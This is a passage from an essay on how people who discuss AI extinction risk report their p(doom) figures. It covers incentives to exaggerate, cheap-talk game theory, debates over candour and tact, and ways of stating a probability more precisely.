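| 10 | 1% (no change) | Impossible |

In the last row, even a speaker who claimed to be certain of doom would move him only to 5.5%. Before anyone began to exaggerate, an honest report of 10% could have moved him that far. The first people to inflate their numbers gain influence, but they reduce the influence of everyone who speaks after them, including those who never exaggerated.

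Someone replied to thebigmuscle that they had the opposite incentive, because people in their circles judge them for having a high p(doom). At work, they felt pressure to give a lower figure than they believed. thebigmuscle answered that fear of judgement was separate from the wish to change a friend's mind. Both can affect the same person, who might want to say 19% to persuade a friend and 5% to keep a colleague's respect. A listener who knows about both pressures can't tell whether the number they hear is too high or too low.

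The same person also asked whether the friend would be equally tempted to exaggerate, by saying 0.1% to bring the speaker down. If people average percentages, the friend has little to gain. An honest 1% moves the speaker from 10% to 5.5%, and even a claim of zero would move her only to 5%. If people instead average odds, using the geometric mean from the example about Hinton's colleagues, the temptation is symmetric. The speaker would have to claim 55% to bring her friend to 10%, and the friend would have to claim about 0.09% to bring her to 1%, so each would have to exaggerate their odds by a factor of 11.

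thebigmuscle still felt that people with high estimates had a stronger moral reason to exaggerate, but couldn't explain why. Perhaps it is that someone who expects everyone to die sees more at stake in the conversation. But a person who thinks that fear of AI will delay cures for cancer may feel just as justified in shading her number down.

### What a listener can learn from a biased adviser

Listeners in the example above discount by a fixed rule. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which sets out the standard theory of cheap talk, analyzes what happens when the listener knows exactly how the speaker is biased and both reason it through.

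A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the simplest case. An adviser knows a true number, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A listener who doesn't know it has to choose a number and wants to match the true one. In this example, the adviser wants the listener to choose a number 0.1 higher than the true one. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they wanted.

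Full honesty can't last here. If the listener believed every word, an adviser who saw 0.5 would say 0.6 and get exactly what she wanted, so the listener would stop believing her. Another outcome, called babbling, is always possible. In it, the adviser's words have no connection with the truth, and the listener ignores them and chooses 0.5.

Between these extremes, the adviser can credibly say either "low" or "high". Let c be the dividing line. A listener who hears "low" knows only that the truth is between 0 and c, so he chooses the middle, c/2. If he hears "high", he chooses (1 + c)/2. An adviser who sees a truth of exactly c must find the two words equally attractive, or she would want to move the line. The number she wants, c + 0.1, therefore has to lie halfway between the listener's two choices:

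c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 0.3.

The listener chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". If the truth is 0.25, the adviser wants him to choose 0.35. Saying "low" puts his choice 0.20 below that, and exaggerating by saying "high" would put it 0.30 above, so she truthfully says "low". If the truth is 0.35, she wants him to choose 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so she truthfully says "high".

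Adding a "medium" doesn't work because, by the same reasoning, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. Lecture notes from Columbia University state the general theorem that every such game has a largest number of ranges the adviser can credibly distinguish. That number is seven when the bias is 0.01, and only babbling is possible when the bias is 0.25 or more.

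The adviser gains nothing from her bias on average. The listener chooses 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average truth. Her bias only makes his choices less precise, which hurts her too. Her expected loss is about 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if she could prove that she always told the exact truth, even though the listener would then never choose as high a number as she wanted. An advocate who wants people to be more worried than the facts justify would therefore still do better, over many conversations, with a reputation for never exaggerating.

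Liron Shapira asks guests on his debate show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), but he too thinks the number conveys little. It may convey only about one *bit*, as much as a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely. The useful part, for him, is whether a guest is somewhere between 10% and 90% or is very confident one way or the other. He considers a debate about 30% against 70% a waste of time. But he thinks a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had said above 90% and Ball below 0.1%.

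The adviser's two words carry 0.88 bits, close to Shapira's estimate. She can't convey more because the listener distrusts her, while Shapira doesn't want more because small differences don't change what anyone should do. His coarse reading also holds up well when people exaggerate. If Tegmark really believed 60% and Ball 2%, an audience that took their stated figures literally would still be right that Tegmark was far more worried.

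The model fits p(doom) badly in several ways. Its adviser knows the truth, while a person who states a p(doom) has at most a belief, and may have made it up on the spot. Its listener knows the direction and size of the adviser's bias, but a podcast audience can't easily tell whether a guest is overstating the number to raise the alarm or understating it to seem sensible. The model also assumes that 95% is as likely as 5% before anyone speaks. The median among AI researchers is 5%, so a dividing line at 30% would put most of them under "low", and the listener would learn very little. The model also assumes that lying does the speaker no harm in itself, whereas real speakers risk their reputations and may hate saying what they don't believe. A speaker who dislikes lying can convey more than the model allows.

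### Calls for more candour

Some campaigners think the most common fault among people who worry about AI is hiding what they believe. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe made this case in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people who privately wanted the development of human-level AI to stop but thought stopping it was impossible. In public, these people argued for milder measures so that politicians would take them seriously, and they took care never to say anything false.

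Leahy and Gabe call this lying because they think hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie, whatever the intention. They also think it fails as a strategy, because everyone who keeps quiet makes those who speak look more extreme, and company heads can then dismiss a halt as a fringe idea. In their essay, they ask leading organisations to state publicly that there is "more than a 10% chance" of everyone dying unless progress stops. Hubinger posted the same figure almost three years later.

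Critics objected to the word "lying". One commenter pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. The same applies to someone who would prefer a halt but supports safety rules. A follow-up essay, *on lies and liars*, criticizes a reader who defended omissions by arguing that the oath witnesses take in court wouldn't need to mention "the whole truth" if omission were already a lie. The reader is right that omission and falsehood are different, but the oath forbids both, so it is a strange defence of omission.

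A participant in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that when people don't state their beliefs, honesty becomes harder for everyone else, but she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She used to make the same complaint, but grew more sympathetic to people who work with government after she moved to Washington.

Nate Soares argued in 2025 that candour also persuades better. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that he had a much bigger fear, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity. He thought this could start within three years.

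Soares's other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and a friend of Soares's who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, arguing that a politician who hears that everyone may die, and then reads a bill about annual reports, will suspect that the bill's real purpose is something else, such as protecting large companies from competition. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

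Soares's best evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky, which states their fears bluntly. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Soares reports these refusals himself, which makes his account more credible, but five endorsements can't show how an ordinary legislator would respond to blunt talk.

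Courage in this sense requires a person who thinks the risk is 25% to say so, even when everyone else in the room says 90%, so it doesn't justify exaggerating. Some AI safety researchers raised a related difficulty with Soares's advice. People who think disaster is fairly unlikely also worry that a badly designed halt could make things worse, so they can't honestly say "this should stop" without qualification.

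In a 2018 essay on what he calls meta-honesty, Yudkowsky accepts that nearly everyone would lie in some situations, for instance to protect a fugitive from murderers. He suggests that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and never lie about when they would lie. Under this rule, an advocate could refuse to give her p(doom), but if someone asked whether she would ever inflate it for a good cause, she would have to answer truthfully. If she said yes, she could hardly expect people to believe her figures afterwards.

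### Tact, emphasis and silence

The first argument for choosing one's emphasis is that some harms move people more than others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends talking to the public about harms close to their own lives, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health, instead of extinction. A 2026 essay, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, agrees and cites a trial by the British research group Social Change Lab. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction came last with 14.

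The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people to London, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. The trial is much better evidence, but it concerns the general public. According to the same essay, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures by talking about extinction. Soares's dinner guests may therefore have been tactful with people who would have responded better to blunt talk of extinction.

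An advocate who fears extinction but also cares about children's safety online can campaign on children's safety without saying anything false. She misleads people only if they end up wrong about something that matters to them, such as which laws she will ask for next. Sceptics about extinction also campaign on concerns other than their main one. Dean Ball told an interviewer that his public writing had stressed innovation because that argument made sense to people at the time. He believed the argument, but his deeper motive was concern about who would hold power in the long run.

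An advocate who believes the risk is 20% can avoid saying so in several ways, some more honest than others.

| What she says | What she is doing | What her listener may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd say 40%." | Lying | That she believes 40% |
| "A Nobel laureate says more than 50%." | Selecting evidence to alarm | That experts in general agree |
| "The typical AI researcher says 5%." | Selecting evidence to reassure | That she agrees |
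| "I don't give numbers for this." | Declining | That she has no opinion, or an embarrassing one |

Listeners can't protect themselves against a lie, but they can partly guard against selective reporting by asking what a speaker with the opposite aim would have told them and looking that up. An adjusted figure like Hinton's 10–20% isn't selective if the speaker explains what went into it.

Declining to give a number is honest, but listeners may still draw conclusions from it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a type of model in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify what they say. Listeners in such models tend to take silence as bad news. For example, a seller who could show a car's service record but doesn't is probably hiding something. The same reasoning would suggest that an AI company's head who refuses to state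 a p(doom) has a high one, and that a campaigner who refuses has a low one. But these inferences should be much weaker, because nobody can verify a p(doom) and many people refuse to give one because they think such numbers are meaningless.

### What listeners take a percentage to mean

Even a sincere number can mislead. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) describes a common argument. An employee of an AI company says there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. A critic accuses her of pretending to have a scientific model. Someone else replies that a probability is only a report of what she personally thinks.

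Dean Valentine has some sympathy with the critic. Most percentages experts give, such as the chance of rain or of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure, so listeners assume that this one does too. He gives the example of a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits that he guessed. The client would be angry, even if 0.05% was the adviser's honest opinion.

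The assumption could make a large difference. Suppose a listener starts at 1% and hears an expert say 20%. If he thinks the number was calculated and gives it nine tenths of the weight, he moves to about 18%. If he thinks it is a personal judgement and gives it one fifth of the weight, he moves to about 5%. Valentine offers no data on what listeners assume, and some clearly assume the opposite, since many people dismissed Hubinger's figure as marketing. Researchers could find out by giving all participants the same figure and telling only half of them how the expert arrived at it.

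Valentine suggests four other wordings and admits that each has a cost.

- The speaker can explain everything: no good models exist, researchers disagree about the assumptions, and she would say 20% if forced. This is the most accurate, but journalists will probably quote only the number.
- She can replace the number with words, such as "a small but serious chance". This avoids false precision but loses the estimate.
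- She can cite a survey of researchers. The statement is true, but it isn't her own answer. If she believes 20% and the survey median is 5%, her audience will think she is a quarter as worried as she is.
- She can refuse to give a figure, because the uncertainty is too deep, and add that the risk is far too high. That leaves her priorities clear and almost everything else vague.

The first option seems best for anyone who controls the final text, such as the author of an article. In a short interview, the second at least can't be quoted as a bare percentage.

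### Belief and plausibility

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested giving more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and must decide what to say about the next roll.

*Belief*, in Lohn's technical sense, measures the evidence in favour. You know that one of the die's six sides has a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%. *Plausibility* is what remains after you subtract the evidence against. You know that two sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had seen all six sides, the three figures would be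 the same.

Lohn divides an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A bare "20%" doesn't show how large each part is, so the invented speakers below could all say it.

| What the speaker means by "20%" | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
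| "I know the odds, and they are 1 in 5." | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| "I know very little, and it points 4 to 1 against." | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2% | 92% |
| "I have some evidence for it and none against." | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 100% |

The differences grow when an analyst combines experts' estimates. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts say 15% and 20%. If neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, each adds to the case for it, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remaining 85% and 80% instead represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the experts mostly strengthen the case against one, and one standard rule gives a combined figure of only about 4%. The first result is about eight times the second, yet hardly any interviewer asks experts what the remaining percentage represents.

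Lohn recommends that officials continue to ask for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These are good questions, and an expert can answer them in ordinary words. The Belief and Plausibility numbers are more doubtful. Lohn acknowledges that they are still attempts to quantify the unknowable, that experts have less practice with them than with probabilities, and that the rules for combining them sometimes give strange results.

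They also give advocates a wider choice of persuasive figures. A campaigner could truthfully say that catastrophe is 92% plausible, and a company could truthfully say that the evidence supports only 2%. Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may push governments to act, and sees this as a possible benefit. An advocate who wants to inform people would have to give both numbers every time, but a headline writer would report only one of them.

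### Rewriting a bare "20%"

Most of what a bare figure leaves out can go into a few sentences. An invented safety researcher who has so far said only "my p(doom) is 20%" might write this instead:

> I think there is about a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, if companies keep building more capable systems and governments set no new limits. This is my own judgement after ten years in the field, and I didn't calculate it or average it with anyone else's. There is little evidence either way.

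| Part | What "20%" left open | What the new version specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction, a takeover or a dictatorship | Every human being dies |
| Time limit | Ten years, a century or ever | By 2050 |
| Condition | Whether the figure allows for new laws | No new limits on AI |
| Basis | A model, a survey or a guess | Judgement, with little evidence either way |
| Whose view | Hers, or a blend of her colleagues' | Hers alone |

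The condition that governments set no new limits is easy to overlook, but because she states it, a reader can ask what she thinks would happen if governments did set some.

The rewritten version is too long for a television interview. Schneider's experience suggests that anything in a separate sentence is easy to cut, since his critics regularly left out his last sentence, where he hoped to be both honest and effective. A speaker can protect herself a little by putting the qualifications in the same sentence as the number, as in "My guess is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050 if nobody slows it down." A journalist can still shorten that, but only by breaking up the sentence. The longer version can go on the researcher's website, as Schneider recommended, for anyone who wants to know the basis for the guess.

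Defining an event precisely makes some kinds of inconsistency easier to catch, although a researcher who believes the probability is 10% can still write "20%" just as easily. If she tells donors 20% and investors 5% without defining the event, she can say that she had different events in mind. She can't use that explanation if she has told both groups that she means the death of every human being by 2050 with no new limits.
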